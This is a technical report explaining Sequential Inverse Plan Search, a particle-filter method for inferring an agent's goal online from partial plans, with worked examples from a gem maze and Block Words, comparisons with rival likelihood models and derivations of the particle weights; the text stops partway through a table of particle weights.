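# Sequential Monte Carlo over partial plans for online goal inference

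## The problem and the ideas needed to follow the method

Goal inference is the task of estimating, from an agent's behaviour, how probable each of its possible goals is. The agent may be a person, a robot or a program. The task is online when the observer updates the estimate after every observation. This matters in practice because an observer who infers the goal only after the agent has failed to reach it can do little to help.

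In inverse planning, a common approach to goal inference, an observer estimates how likely a planner with each possible goal would be to act as the agent did, and favours the goals that make those actions likely. Sequential Monte Carlo over partial plans does this as the agent acts. The observer keeps a weighted set of guesses, each pairing a goal with a partial plan the agent may have formed so far, and revises the set after each action. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced the best-known version, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS).

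### Which gem does the agent want?

One example is a maze that holds a red, a yellow and a blue gem. Locked doors block some corridors, and keys lie on the floor. Each key can be used once, to open one door. The agent walks to a key and picks it up, and the observer has to infer which gem the agent is after.

The red gem needs no key in this maze, so it is now less likely to be the goal. The agent then ignores a second key and unlocks a door, which suggests it is heading for the yellow gem. But then it goes back for the key it left behind. It wanted the blue gem, which requires getting through a second door, and it had set off with one key too few.

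SIPS changes its probabilities at roughly the points where a human observer would. The probability is spread over all three gems at first, shifts towards yellow when the agent takes the first key, shifts further when it opens the door, and moves to blue when it turns back. An observer who assumed perfect planning would have ruled out blue much earlier, because an efficient agent heading for the blue gem would have collected both keys on the way.

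### Bayes' rule, and the plan nobody sees

Write g for a goal and o₁…oₜ for the observations up to time t. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each goal in the light of those observations:

P(g | o₁…oₜ) = P(o₁…oₜ | g) · P(g) / Σ P(o₁…oₜ | g′) · P(g′)

The sum in the denominator runs over every candidate goal g′ and makes the posterior probabilities add up to 1. P(g) is the prior, the probability of the goal before any behaviour is observed. P(o₁…oₜ | g) is the likelihood, the probability of the observed behaviour if g were the goal. If the three gems start out equally probable and the likelihoods are 0.02 for red, 0.10 for yellow and 0.08 for blue, the posterior probabilities are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. Only the ratios between likelihoods affect this result, so it doesn't matter that all of them are small.

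Nearly all the difficulty is in computing the likelihood. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, computed it from a noisily rational planner. For each goal, they computed the expected cost of every action in every state, then assumed that the agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × value), where value is negative expected cost. The agent almost always takes the best action when β is large and acts erratically when β is small. This model is called a Boltzmann agent.

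In that scheme the goal leads straight to a distribution over actions. Real agents put a plan in between, and two agents with the same goal can hold different plans. Imagine that 70 per cent of agents who want the blue gem fetch both keys first, while 30 per cent set off with one. If the observer sees an agent set off with one key, the likelihood under "blue" is about 0.3. An observer who considered only the best plan would put it at zero. The plan is a hidden variable, and the correct likelihood adds up over all the plans the agent might have:

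P(o₁…oₜ | g) = Σ P(o₁…oₜ | p) · P(p | g), summed over plans p

Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), wrote down essentially this sum and then replaced it with its largest term, because planners are good at finding one low-cost plan and bad at listing them all. They acknowledged that this can distort the probabilities. If a goal has four plans of equally low cost and only one fits what the agent did, the behaviour should be a third as likely as its absence, but their approximation makes the two equally likely.

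Zhi-Xuan and colleagues keep the sum and let the plan change over time. Their posterior is

P(g | o₁…oₜ) ∝ P(g) · Σ ∏ P(o′ | s′) · P(s′ | s, a) · P(a | s, p) · P(p | s, p⁻, g)

The product runs over time steps, and the sum runs over every possible history of states s, actions a and plans p. The factors, read from right to left, describe one time step. The agent updates its previous plan p⁻ to p given its state and goal, then picks an action from the plan. The action changes the state to s′, and the observer receives a possibly noisy observation o′ of that state. Nobody can evaluate this sum exactly outside toy problems, because it has too many terms. With four possible moves per step, twenty steps already allow about a trillion action sequences, and the sum must also include the possible plans behind each one.

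### A particle filter in plain steps

Sequential Monte Carlo, also known as particle filtering, approximates the intractable sum with a manageable number of samples. Each sample, or particle, is one complete hypothesis, which here consists of a goal and a history of partial plans, actions and states.

1. Draw N goals from the prior. Each becomes a particle with an empty plan and a weight of 1.
2. Extend every particle when a new observation is due, by simulating what an agent with that goal and that plan would do next.
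3. Weight the particles: multiply each one's weight by the probability of the actual observation, given the state the particle has reached.
4. Resample if too few particles still count. This means drawing N new particles from the old set with chances proportional to weight, so that strong particles multiply and weak ones vanish, and then making the weights equal again. Return to step 2.

In symbols, with wᵢ for the weight of particle i and sᵢ for its simulated state, step 3 sets wᵢ to wᵢ · P(oₜ | sᵢ). Dividing by the total gives the normalised weight

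w̃ᵢ = wᵢ / (w₁ + … + w_N)

and the estimated probability of a goal is the sum of the normalised weights of the particles that carry it.

The standard measure of how many particles still count is the effective sample size:

ESS = (w₁ + … + w_N)² / (w₁² + … + w_N²)

When all N weights are equal this comes to N. When one particle has all the weight it comes to 1.

Suppose an observer has six particles, two for each gem, and the agent steps left, towards a key. Both blue particles and one yellow particle hold plans that predicted this step, while neither red particle does. The observation has probability 0.9 under a particle that predicted the step and 0.1 under one that did not. The weights are now 0.9 and 0.9 for blue, 0.9 and 0.1 for yellow, and 0.1 and 0.1 for red. Dividing by their total of 3.0 gives probabilities of 0.60 for blue, 0.33 for yellow and 0.07 for red, and the effective sample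 size falls from 6 to about 3.7. If only one particle, a blue one, also predicts the next step, the probability of blue rises to 0.88, but the effective sample size falls to about 1.5. After two observations, the estimate depends mostly on a single guess about the agent's plan. This concentration of weight on a few particles, known as degeneracy, is the main practical problem with particle filters.

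The steps above extend particles by simulating the agent without using the new observation. The observer can instead draw extensions from another distribution, called a proposal, provided the weights correct for it. Liao, Patterson and colleagues (2007) give the general rule in *Learning and Inferring Transportation Routines*. The new weight is the old weight multiplied by the probability of the observation and the probability of the extension under the model, then divided by the extension's probability under the proposal. If the proposal is the model itself, the last two factors cancel and the rule reduces to step 3. A proposal that takes the observation into account wastes fewer particles but takes more work to design and run.

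### Why the observer should not plan everything in advance

The plans still have to be produced, and planning takes most of the computation. An observer who models the agent as a Boltzmann agent must first compute the value of actions throughout the state space, separately for each goal. The usual method, value iteration, sweeps over the states repeatedly until the estimates settle. The maze with the gems has about 100,000 states, because each state combines the agent's position with which keys it holds and which doors are open.

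Zhi-Xuan and colleagues timed SIPS against a full-planning baseline. The baseline took 3,326 seconds to prepare for three gems, and its value estimates had still not converged, and it gave each gem a probability of one third throughout. SIPS took 3.3 seconds to start. The two programs ran on different machines and in different languages, so the thousandfold difference calls for some caution, but the baseline also examined far more states, 250,000 against about 2,100 for SIPS.

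Calling a classical planner for each goal takes less computation than value iteration, but it is still slow for an online observer, which would ideally update its answer after each action. Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 scheme solves two planning problems per goal, one for the optimal plan that fits the observations and one for the optimal plan that does not, so 20 candidate goals require solving 40 problems. On their word-stacking task, an optimal planner took roughly 1,200 to 2,100 seconds on average to produce a single answer. A fast greedy planner took 53 seconds, but with half of the agent's actions visible, the true word was among its top-ranked answers only 54 per cent of the time.

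SIPS avoids most of this work by assuming that the agent can't plan everything either. The agent searches up to a limit called the search budget, forms a partial plan towards a promising intermediate state, and carries it out. It plans again when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens. For example, an agent that plans and performs two actions, then plans and performs three more, has called its planner twice in five steps.

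The observer also saves computation. If a particle's hypothesised plan already covers the current state, the observer extends the particle by reading the next action from that plan. It calls the planner only when a particle's plan has run out or doesn't cover an unexpected state, and each call is a short search. It never has to finish a plan for a goal that early observations have already made very unlikely.

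SIPS moves some of the computation from the start to the running of the filter. In the gem maze, it took 0.70 seconds per additional step, while the baseline took 0.12 because it had done its planning beforehand. In a taxi-driving problem with only 125 states, full planning was faster, averaging 0.16 seconds per step against 2.55 for SIPS. Planning a little at a time is worthwhile when the state space is too large to solve outright.

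### The two test settings

The gem maze is an instance of Doors, Keys and Gems, one of the two most important settings in this report. It has three possible goals, one per gem. It is useful because each key works only once, so an agent can take an action it cannot undo. In another of the examples from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, the blue gem is behind more than one door, and the agent needs two more keys from the bottom of the maze to reach it. The agent ignores those keys, uses its only key on the first door because that brings it closer to the gem, and gets stuck where no plan leads to the gem. A method that scores each goal by the actions still needed to complete it therefore cannot score the blue gem, although an onlooker can easily tell that the agent was trying to reach it.

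In Block Words, an agent stacks lettered blocks into a tower that spells a word, and an observer must guess the word before the tower is finished. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use five candidate words and about 100,000 states. The idea goes back to an example in *Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009), with the blocks T, S, E, R, Y and A and the candidates "year", "yeast" and "tray". The observer sees the agent lift T off A, lift R off E, and pick up T. Each word can be built in 14 moves from the starting position, but only "tray" can be built in 14 moves that include those three in that order. The agent can always undo a mistake by taking a block off again. The word is hard to infer because the candidates share letters and because early moves that only clear blocks out of the way can serve several words.

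### Where the method comes from

Bayesian inverse planning began as a theory of how people understand one another. In *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005), Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum proposed inverting a model of a rational agent, and their 2009 paper tested the idea in detail. Sixteen participants watched a dot move through a 17-by-9 grid with three marked goals and a wall, and rated the goals whenever the animation paused. In one pair of animations, the dot took the same path around the wall, but one animation had a gap in the wall that offered a short cut to goal B. Participants rated B lower when the gap was there because they took account of a route the agent chose not to take, as Baker and colleagues' model also does.

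*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) extended the approach to inferring what the agent believes and sees. In its example, a student passes a Korean food truck, looks around a corner, finds a Lebanese truck and walks back to the Korean one. People infer that he was hoping for a third truck, the Mexican one, which is not there.

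Plan recognition in AI had long relied on hand-made plan libraries. Ramírez and Geffner's 2009 paper replaced the library with a planner and kept exactly those goals for which some optimal plan fits the observations, so a single wasteful step could eliminate the true goal. Their 2010 paper fixed this by ranking goals by probability. It set the odds of the observed behaviour, given a goal, to exp(−βΔ), where Δ is the cost of the lowest-cost plan that fits the observations minus the cost of the lowest-cost plan that does not. In their example, an agent wanders across an 11-by-11 grid to one of six goals. The old rule would have rejected all six, but the new one settled on the right goal by the eleventh step.

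Particle filters came into goal inference from a separate line of work on tracking people with sensors. In *Policy Recognition in the Abstract Hidden Markov Model*, first published in 2002, Bui, Venkatesh and West (2011) described an agent's behaviour as a hierarchy of policies, each handing control to more specific ones below it. Tracking such a hierarchy exactly becomes exponentially harder as levels are added. They avoided this by sampling some of the hidden variables and calculating the rest exactly, and applied the method to people moving through a building under video surveillance.

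In *Learning and Inferring Transportation Routines* (2004), Liao, Fox and Kautz predicted a traveller's destination from GPS readings and flagged abnormal behaviour such as boarding the wrong bus. The longer 2007 version added an application that helps people with cognitive impairments use public transport.

These filters worked online and handled noise, but they contained no planner. As Baker and colleagues pointed out in 2009, Bui's group took the link from goals to actions as given, and Liao's group had to learn it from a large record of past behaviour. Neither method could predict what an agent would do in a maze it had never entered. SIPS puts a planner inside the particle filter, so the observer can generate the agent's likely plans from a description of the maze and a goal.

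## Building a model of how the agent plans

A particle filter needs a model to simulate from. In SIPS the model is an agent that plans a few steps, carries them out and plans again, and the observer's estimate of the goal depends heavily on how well that model fits. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote it as a generative model, a program that makes random draws and produces behaviour of the kind an observer sees. It has five parts, in which "~" stands for a random draw:

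1. Goal prior: g ~ P(g)
2. Plan update: pₜ ~ P(pₜ | sₜ, pₜ₋₁, g)
3. Action selection: aₜ ~ P(aₜ | sₜ, pₜ)
4. State transition: sₜ₊₁ ~ P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)
5. Observation noise: oₜ₊₁ ~ P(oₜ₊₁ | sₜ₊₁)

The program draws the goal once, at the start. The other four parts run again at every time step.

### The goal, the world and the observer's view

SIPS describes states and goals in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard notation for planning problems. In the gem maze, numbers represent the agent's position, and true-or-false facts describe the keys and doors. A goal is a condition on the state, such as the agent having the blue gem. The goal prior can be any distribution over these conditions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave every candidate goal the same probability in their accuracy tests.

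The state transition follows from the PDDL description, which lists each action's preconditions and effects. For example, to unlock a door, the agent must be next to it and hold a key, and afterwards the door is open and the key is gone. Every action in the experiments is deterministic, although PDDL has an extension for actions that succeed only some of the time.

The last part of the model covers what the observer sees. It adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to each number in the state and corrupts each true-or-false fact with probability 0.05. These settings determine how much weight a particle loses for a wrong prediction. A particle that places the agent one square from its observed position gets about one three-thousandth of the weight it would get for the right square. A particle that is wrong about one fact, such as whether a door is open, gets one nineteenth of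 the weight it would get if it were right. Without noise, a single wrong prediction would reduce a particle's weight to zero.

### When the agent plans, and for how long

The plan update is the part that sets SIPS apart from earlier models. A plan here is a lookup table that gives an action for a time step and a state. At each step the program does the following:

1. Look up the current time step in the existing plan. If there is an entry and it covers the current state, keep the plan as it is and skip the remaining steps.
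2. Otherwise, draw a search budget η, the number of states the agent will examine.
3. Search from the current state towards the goal until the budget runs out or the search reaches the goal.
4. Add the partial plan from this search to the end of the old one.

Action selection then looks up the next action in the table. This step is deterministic, so an agent with a given plan in a given state always takes the same action. Any inefficient behavior by the simulated agent therefore comes from steps 2 and 3.

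The budget comes from a negative binomial distribution with two parameters, r and q. After each state it examines, the agent carries on with probability q and otherwise registers a failure, and it stops searching at the r-th failure. On average it examines q / (1 − q) states before each failure, so the mean budget is

E[η] = r · q / (1 − q)

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues set r = 2 and q = 0.95, which gives 2 × 0.95 / 0.05 = 38 states. The probability of a budget of exactly n states is then

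P(η = n) = (n + 1) · 0.05² · 0.95ⁿ

The most likely budgets are 18 and 19. About one draw in ten is below 10, and about one in thirty is 100 or more. This shape was chosen because very short plans are of little use to an agent and very long ones take too much effort. With r = 1, the distribution would peak at zero.

A budget of 38 states is tiny for a maze with about 100,000 states. An agent with this budget can usually find its way across a room, but it may well set off for a gem before working out how many keys it needs.

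### A noisy version of A* search

Within the budget, the agent searches with a modified form of A*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths. A* keeps a list of states that it has reached but not yet examined. It gives each one a score,

f(s, g) = c(s) + h(s, g)

where c(s) is the cost of getting from the start of the search to s, and h(s, g) is the heuristic, a quick estimate of the cost still to come. Ordinary A* always examines the state with the lowest score next. SIPS picks the next state at random, with probability

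P(s) ∝ exp(−f(s, g) / γ)

where γ sets the amount of noise. When the budget runs out, the agent adopts the path to the state it picked last.

Suppose the gem is four squares to the right and three squares up, and the heuristic is the Manhattan distance, which counts horizontal and vertical squares and ignores walls. Each step costs 1. A step right or up brings the agent one square closer, so f is 7, while a step left or down takes it one square farther away, so f is 9. With γ = 2, the agent examines each of the two closer squares with probability 0.37 and each of the two farther ones with probability 0.13. With γ = 0.1, the value in the main experiments, it examines each closer square with probability almost exactly one half, and each farther one is about 500 million times less likely.

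At γ = 0.1 the search is close to ordinary A* with random tie-breaking, at least when every step has a cost of 1. Most of the variety in the agent's plans comes from the ties and the random budget, while the mistakes mainly come from the heuristic. Picking up a key takes one action and brings the agent no closer to the gem in Manhattan distance, so it raises f by 1. That makes it about 22,000 times less likely to be chosen than an option that keeps f the same. The search reaches the key only after it has used up the states with lower f, and a small budget can run out before then.

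### A later version with the noise in the actions

The same research group has since changed the agent. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues study Block Words with any English word as a possible goal, using an agent that plans by real-time heuristic search. The agent stores an estimate of the remaining cost to the goal for each state it has encountered. At each step, it searches outwards from its current state, up to a budget B, and corrects these estimates based on the results. It then acts and uses the corrected estimates in its next search.

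Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, give the correction for one form of this search, Real-Time Adaptive A*. Written in terms of cost, the new estimate for a state s inside the searched area is

h(s) ← c(s_f) + h(s_f) − c(s)

where s_f is the state at which the search stopped and c is the cost from the starting point. If the search stops six steps out, at a state with an estimated nine steps to go, the whole trip should take 15 steps. A state two steps along the way therefore gets a new estimate of 13, even if the heuristic originally put it at 8. Over several searches the agent learns in this way that a wall or a locked door makes a promising route longer than it looked.

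The search contains no random draws. Chance enters afterwards, when the agent picks an action:

P(a | s) = exp(−β · Q̂(s, a)) / Σ exp(−β · Q̂(s, a′))

Here Q̂(s, a) is the estimated cost of reaching the goal if the agent starts with action a, and the sum runs over all available actions a′. If one action leads to the goal in 10 steps and the only alternative takes 12, an agent with β = 1 chooses the shorter route with probability 0.88. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) uses the same rule, except that the agent estimates costs from the state it believes it is in. The observer therefore infers goals and beliefs together.

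The agent in the first version draws a plan at random and follows it faithfully, while the agent in the second computes its estimates deterministically and follows them unreliably. In the second version, two agents with the same goal, β and budget form the same estimates in the same situation, so the sum over hidden plans reduces to a single term and the observer can calculate the probability of each action directly. Scoring every goal exactly takes work proportional to G × B × T, for G goals, a budget of B and T time steps. For five words, 20 steps and a budget of 100, that is at most 10,000 search iterations.

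The disadvantage shows when a bad plan leads an agent on a long detour, such as six steps in the wrong direction. If one plan in ten would be bad in this way, the first version gives the whole detour a probability of about 0.1. The second version treats each wrong step as a separate error, so at 0.12 per step, six of them have a probability of about three in a million. It can still account for the detour if the search budget is so small that the agent's estimates are wrong and the wrong direction looks best. But in their version of the gem maze, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allowed each search up to 262,144 states, aiming to estimate the optimal values. An agent with that budget should rarely plan badly, so β has to account for nearly all of its inefficiency.

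### Two simpler models of a fallible agent

Both versions of SIPS have simpler rivals that need no partial plans. One is the Boltzmann agent of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward behind a behaviour by Bayes' rule. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used it as their full-planning baseline, with the likelihood

P(a | s, g) = exp(α · Q(s, a)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1 and α plays the same part as β above. The formula is nearly that of the later SIPS agent, with value in place of cost. The difference is that the baseline plans in full, so its agent knows the true value of every action and merely slips when choosing.

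The Boltzmann model explains occasional random missteps well. It explains backtracking less well, because it treats undoing an earlier step as just another misstep. When the agent in the gem maze went back for its second key, the baseline still gave the yellow gem a high probability.

Discounting also biases the model towards nearby goals. The baseline multiplied future reward by 0.9 for each step of delay. If a gem is 5 steps away, a step towards it is worth 0.66 and a step away from it 0.53. If the gem is 20 steps away, the values are 0.14 and 0.11. With α = 5, the agent is 1.9 times as likely to step towards the near gem as away from it, but only 1.1 times as likely for the distant one. A step that brings the agent closer to both gems therefore counts as evidence for the near one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues saw this bias in the gem maze, where it led the baseline to favour the red gem initially.

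The other rival scores whole plans by their length. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues adapted it from Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 scheme, and its likelihood is

P(p | g) ∝ exp(−β · (|p| − |p*|))

where |p| is the number of actions in the plan and |p*| is the number in the shortest plan for that goal. To score a goal partway through, the observer adds the steps already taken to the shortest way of finishing from the current state, then subtracts |p*|. The result is the excess length.

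This plan-cost likelihood does very well when the agent is efficient. On optimal paths through the gem maze, it ranked the true goal first in every case from the first quarter of the path onwards, while SIPS did so in 73 to 80 per cent of cases. But it needs a new optimal plan for every goal at every step, and it took up to 30 times as long to run as SIPS.

It reacts slowly when an agent corrects a mistake. Suppose the agent wants the blue gem but has left its second key behind, adding six steps to the best route to the gem. With β = 1, blue has a likelihood of exp(−6), or about 0.0025, compared with 1 for yellow. Each step back towards the key leaves the excess for blue unchanged and adds two to the excess for yellow, one for the step itself and one for retracing it. The two likelihoods become equal only after three steps back, and a larger β does not make this happen sooner. In a second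 maze with a similar detour, SIPS switched to the blue gem as soon as the agent turned back.

When a mistake makes the goal unreachable, the plan-cost likelihood has no finished plan to score, and the Boltzmann agent's values are the same for every action. SIPS needs only a partial plan that looked promising when the agent made it.

### What the reviewers doubted

The SIPS agent model has more specific assumptions about planning than either rival, and those assumptions can be challenged. NeurIPS released four reviews of the 2020 paper by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, and one reviewer could not see what the "failures" in the negative binomial distribution stood for, or why a planner should stop after r of them. The reviewer thought a distribution with a suitable shape was not enough without some account of the process that produces it.

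That criticism is fair. Setting r = 1 has a simple interpretation, which is that the agent may give up after any state. With r = 2, the agent has to be ready to give up twice before it does so, and it is hard to say what that corresponds to in a person. In practice, r = 2 makes very small budgets rare, and another distribution with a hump would do the same.

The same reviewer objected to the altered A*, arguing that picking states at random does not help the agent find a passable plan sooner, as one would expect of an agent with limited time, and might make the search loop forever. The reviewer added that versions of A* for agents with limited resources already exist. Looping matters less in SIPS than elsewhere because the budget stops every search. The first objection is still valid, because the noise makes the agent's search worse without saving it any effort. The reviewer later wrote that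 the authors' reply had addressed the concerns well enough.

The other reviewers asked whether real agents plan like this. One described a similar agent that can also keep only a limited number of unexamined states in memory, and added that people's heuristics may differ from those in planning software. Another noted that the agent has a perfect model of its surroundings. A third suggested labelled real-time dynamic programming, a better-established method related to the noisy search. The group later adopted real-time heuristic search, which is closely related to that method.

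### Learning the budget from behaviour

SIPS draws each particle's budgets from a distribution whose parameters, r and q, are fixed in advance. Particles whose budgets better explain the agent's actions get more weight. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) instead learns the budget distribution from data.

They start from a weakness of the Boltzmann agent, which is that its chance of choosing an action depends on the action's true value but not on how hard that value is to find. In their example, an agent chooses an orange star over a blue one when both are easy to find. In another maze, the route to the orange star is just as short but harder to work out, and the agent goes to the blue star. No single set of rewards can explain both choices if the agent always finds the best route, but a limit on how far ahead it can search can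 explain them.

In their model the agent draws a budget η at each step and acts on the result of a search of that length. The probability of an action is a sum over budgets,

P(a | s) = Σ P(η | agent) · P(a | s, R, η)

where R stands for the agent's rewards. Jacob and colleagues fit the budget distribution, and where necessary the rewards, so that the recorded actions become as probable as possible. This looks expensive, because it seems to require a separate search for every budget. It isn't, provided the planner is an anytime algorithm, one that improves its answer step by step and can stop at any point. A search of 20 steps passes through the answers for 1 to 19 steps on the way, so one run covers them all. The noisy A* in SIPS works in a similar way: a search that examines 100 states also yields a partial plan for every smaller budget.

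Jacob and colleagues first tried the method on simulated agents that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead in a maze with five exits. It recovered these five budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44 per cent of the agents' next actions. A Boltzmann model predicted 20 per cent, and its fitted noise levels were about the same for agents with short and long searches. This was an easy test for the method, since the simulated agents planned exactly as it assumed.

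The advantage was much smaller with people. With chess players grouped by rating, the model correctly predicted 44.2 per cent of about 75,000 moves, compared with 43.8 per cent for a rival that fitted a different search setting to each group. More interestingly, the inferred budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed per move, although the model did not assume they would. In a game in which one person describes a colour and another picks it out, the model was slightly less accurate than a Boltzmann version when the researchers grouped rounds by difficulty, and about as accurate when they grouped players by skill.

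The method learns from past behaviour, and its agent, unlike the one in SIPS, does not carry a plan from one step to the next. But its results suggest that search budgets can reflect something real about people, and an observer with records of similar agents could use those records to choose r and q.

### What the user has to choose

The modeller must choose a planner, a heuristic, a search budget and a noise level. The planner must return something useful even when it stops early. A* and real-time heuristic search do this in worlds with discrete states and finitely many actions. For worlds with random events or infinitely many actions, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out sampled futures, or sampling-based motion planners. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) moves towards robotics by inferring intentions with a planner that chooses both a robot's tasks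 and its exact movements, and it allows for limited rationality at both levels.

The heuristic deserves the most thought because it largely determines which mistakes the model can explain. The Manhattan distance ignores walls and doors, so an agent that relies on it walks into dead ends. For one of the failed attempts in the gem maze, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used the walking distance through the maze with all doors open, which describes an agent that sees the walls but forgets about keys. In Block Words, they used a general-purpose heuristic that estimates how hard each condition in the goal is to achieve and adds up the estimates. A heuristic that captured every obstacle would speed up the search, but the modeled agent would then overlook very little.

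The user first has to decide whether the search budget describes the agent or only limits the computer's work. The original model's budget of 38 states represents how little agents plan ahead, while the 262,144 states in the later gem maze are a safety limit. In the open-ended Block Words study, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tried budgets from 5 to 500 iterations and measured the overlap between the model's guesses and human participants' guesses on a scale from 0 to 1. In one typical series, the overlap rose from 0.25 to 0.30 between budgets of 5 and 20, but only to 0.31 at 500. In a simulated household, however, low budgets gave unstable estimates and high ones caused unpredictable delays, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues dropped the search and estimated the remaining cost by counting the items still to fetch and the trips still to make.

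The noise settings γ and β both act on differences in cost, so their values depend on the units of cost. If every cost is multiplied by ten, γ must be multiplied by ten and β divided by ten to keep the agent's behaviour the same. An observer who does not know how careful the agent is can put a prior on β. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used a prior over 33 values between 1/8 and 32 and updated it along with their beliefs about the goal. The original SIPS keeps γ, r and q fixed, and a poor choice can reduce accuracy, especially when the real agent plans much less than the model assumes.

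## Running the filter one observation at a time

SIPS simulates one planning agent per particle and compares each simulation with the real agent after every observation.

### The main loop

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues set out the main procedure in twenty lines of pseudocode. It starts with two steps of preparation:

1. Give each particle a weight of 1, the known starting state, an empty plan and a "no-op", an action that changes nothing.
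2. Draw a goal for each particle from the goal prior.

When observation oₖ arrives, SIPS resamples if the effective sample size is too low. It then takes every particle through four steps:

3. Extend the state. Apply the particle's previous action aₖ₋₁ to its previous state sₖ₋₁ to get the new state sₖ.
4. Extend the plan if necessary. If the plan has no action for step k and state sₖ, run a short search and add the result to the plan.
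5. Select the action. Look up aₖ in the plan.
6. Update the weight. Multiply it by P(oₖ | sₖ), the probability of the observation given the particle's state.

To report an answer, the observer needs two more steps:

7. Normalise. Divide each weight by the total.
8. Sum by goal. Add up the normalised weights of the particles that share a goal.

In step 8, two yellow particles with different plans both add to the probability of yellow. Summing over the particles therefore approximates summing over all the hidden plans an agent might have.

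The no-op on the first pass leaves every particle in the starting state, so o₁ has to be an observation of that state, and the agent's first move shows up only in o₂. If the observer instead passes in the agent's position after its first move as o₁, every particle is one step behind, and even a particle with a perfect plan loses weight each time the agent moves.

The pseudocode doesn't reset the weights to equal values after resampling. Without that step, the filter counts the same evidence twice, once in the number of copies of a strong particle and once in their weights. There is also a small mistake in the last line, which returns the raw weights instead of the normalised ones computed on the line before.

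Long runs need one more precaution. With the noise settings in SIPS, a particle that stays one square away from the agent for 100 steps ends up with about 10⁻³⁴⁷ of the weight of one that matches. Standard floating-point numbers can't hold anything that small, so the computer rounds the weight to zero. Practical implementations therefore store the logarithm ℓᵢ of each weight and add log-likelihoods instead of multiplying. The normalised weights are then

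w̃ᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ − m) / Σ exp(ℓⱼ − m)

where m is the largest of the logarithms. Subtracting m changes nothing in the result and ensures that at least one term in the sum equals 1. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* keeps the weights of its particle-based robot planner in the same form.

### Why the weight is only the observation likelihood

Step 6 ignores the probability of the plan and of the action because of how importance sampling weights samples. According to *Particle Filter Made Simple* (2025), importance sampling approximates a distribution p with samples from another distribution q by weighting each sample in proportion to p / q. If q produces a hypothesis twice as often as p would, each copy of it counts half as much.

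In SIPS, each sample is a particle's whole history of states, plans and actions, together with its goal. The target p is the posterior, which is proportional to

P(g) · ∏ P(sₖ | sₖ₋₁, aₖ₋₁) · P(pₖ | sₖ, pₖ₋₁, g) · P(aₖ | sₖ, pₖ) · P(oₖ | sₖ)

with the product running over all steps so far. SIPS creates the particle by drawing the goal from the prior and then running the agent model, so the probability q of producing this history is

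P(g) · ∏ P(sₖ | sₖ₋₁, aₖ₋₁) · P(pₖ | sₖ, pₖ₋₁, g) · P(aₖ | sₖ, pₖ)

Every factor in q also appears in p. Dividing cancels them all and leaves

w = ∏ P(oₖ | sₖ)

so each new observation multiplies the weight by one more likelihood. The probability of a plan still counts, through the number of particles that hold it. If seven in ten searches for the blue gem start by going left, about seven in ten new blue particles will go left. Multiplying by 0.7 as well would count that preference twice.

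Statisticians call this a bootstrap filter. *Sequential Monte Carlo Methods for System Identification* (2015) describes it as the first working particle filter and cites a 1993 paper by Gordon and colleagues as an early and influential derivation. *Particle Filters and Data Assimilation* (2017) notes that the user needs a formula for the observation likelihood but only has to be able to simulate the step from one state to the next. This suits SIPS because running the noisy A* search once is much easier than calculating the probability that it returns a particular plan, since many budgets and search orders can lead to the same path.

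The derivation also holds when a step depends on everything before it, as the extension of an old plan can. In *Elements of Sequential Monte Carlo*, Naesseth, Lindsten and Schön (2019) write out the target for such models and compare two ways of using the observations. One uses each observation as it arrives, as an online observer must, and the other saves them all for the last step. Both target the same final posterior, but the first often gives more accurate estimates.

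### Extending particles in another way

If the observer draws extensions from a different proposal Q, the factors no longer cancel. Write xₖ for everything a particle adds at step k, meaning its new state, plan and action. The general update, which *MapReduce Particle Filtering with Exact Resampling and Deterministic Runtime* (2017) states for ordinary tracking problems, becomes

wₖ = wₖ₋₁ · P(oₖ | xₖ) · P(xₖ | xₖ₋₁, g) / Q(xₖ | xₖ₋₁, g, oₖ)

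Suppose a group of particles reaches a junction where the agent model goes left with probability 0.3 and right with probability 0.7. The real agent goes left. The likelihood is 0.9 for a particle that also went left and 0.1 for one that went right. If the observer simulates from the model, seven particles in ten go right and end up with a ninth of the weight of those that went left.

Now suppose the observer waits to see the move and then sends particles left with probability 0.8. A particle that goes left has its weight multiplied by 0.9 × 0.3 / 0.8, or 0.34, and one that goes right by 0.1 × 0.7 / 0.2, or 0.35. The weights are almost equal, so nearly all the particles still contribute to the estimate. Raising the probability too far makes the weights uneven. At 0.99, the multiplier is 0.27 for left and 7 for right, so the rare particle that goes right gets about 26 times the weight of one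 that goes left.

The observer also has to know the 0.3 and the 0.7, which are hard to calculate for a randomised planner. This is a good reason for SIPS to use the model as its proposal in the main loop and save more sophisticated proposals for rejuvenation, which randomly changes particles to restore their variety.

### Six particles and two moves

Suppose again that an observer has two particles for each gem, with a likelihood of 0.9 for a match and 0.1 for a mismatch, but this time the agent moves right twice. Observing the starting square multiplies all six weights by the same amount, so it doesn't change their relative sizes.

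| Particle | Plan from its first search | Later searches | Weight after move 1 | Weight after move 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red 1 | down, down, right | none | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Red 2 | down, right, right | none | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Yellow 1 | right, right, up, up | none | 0.9 | 0.81 |
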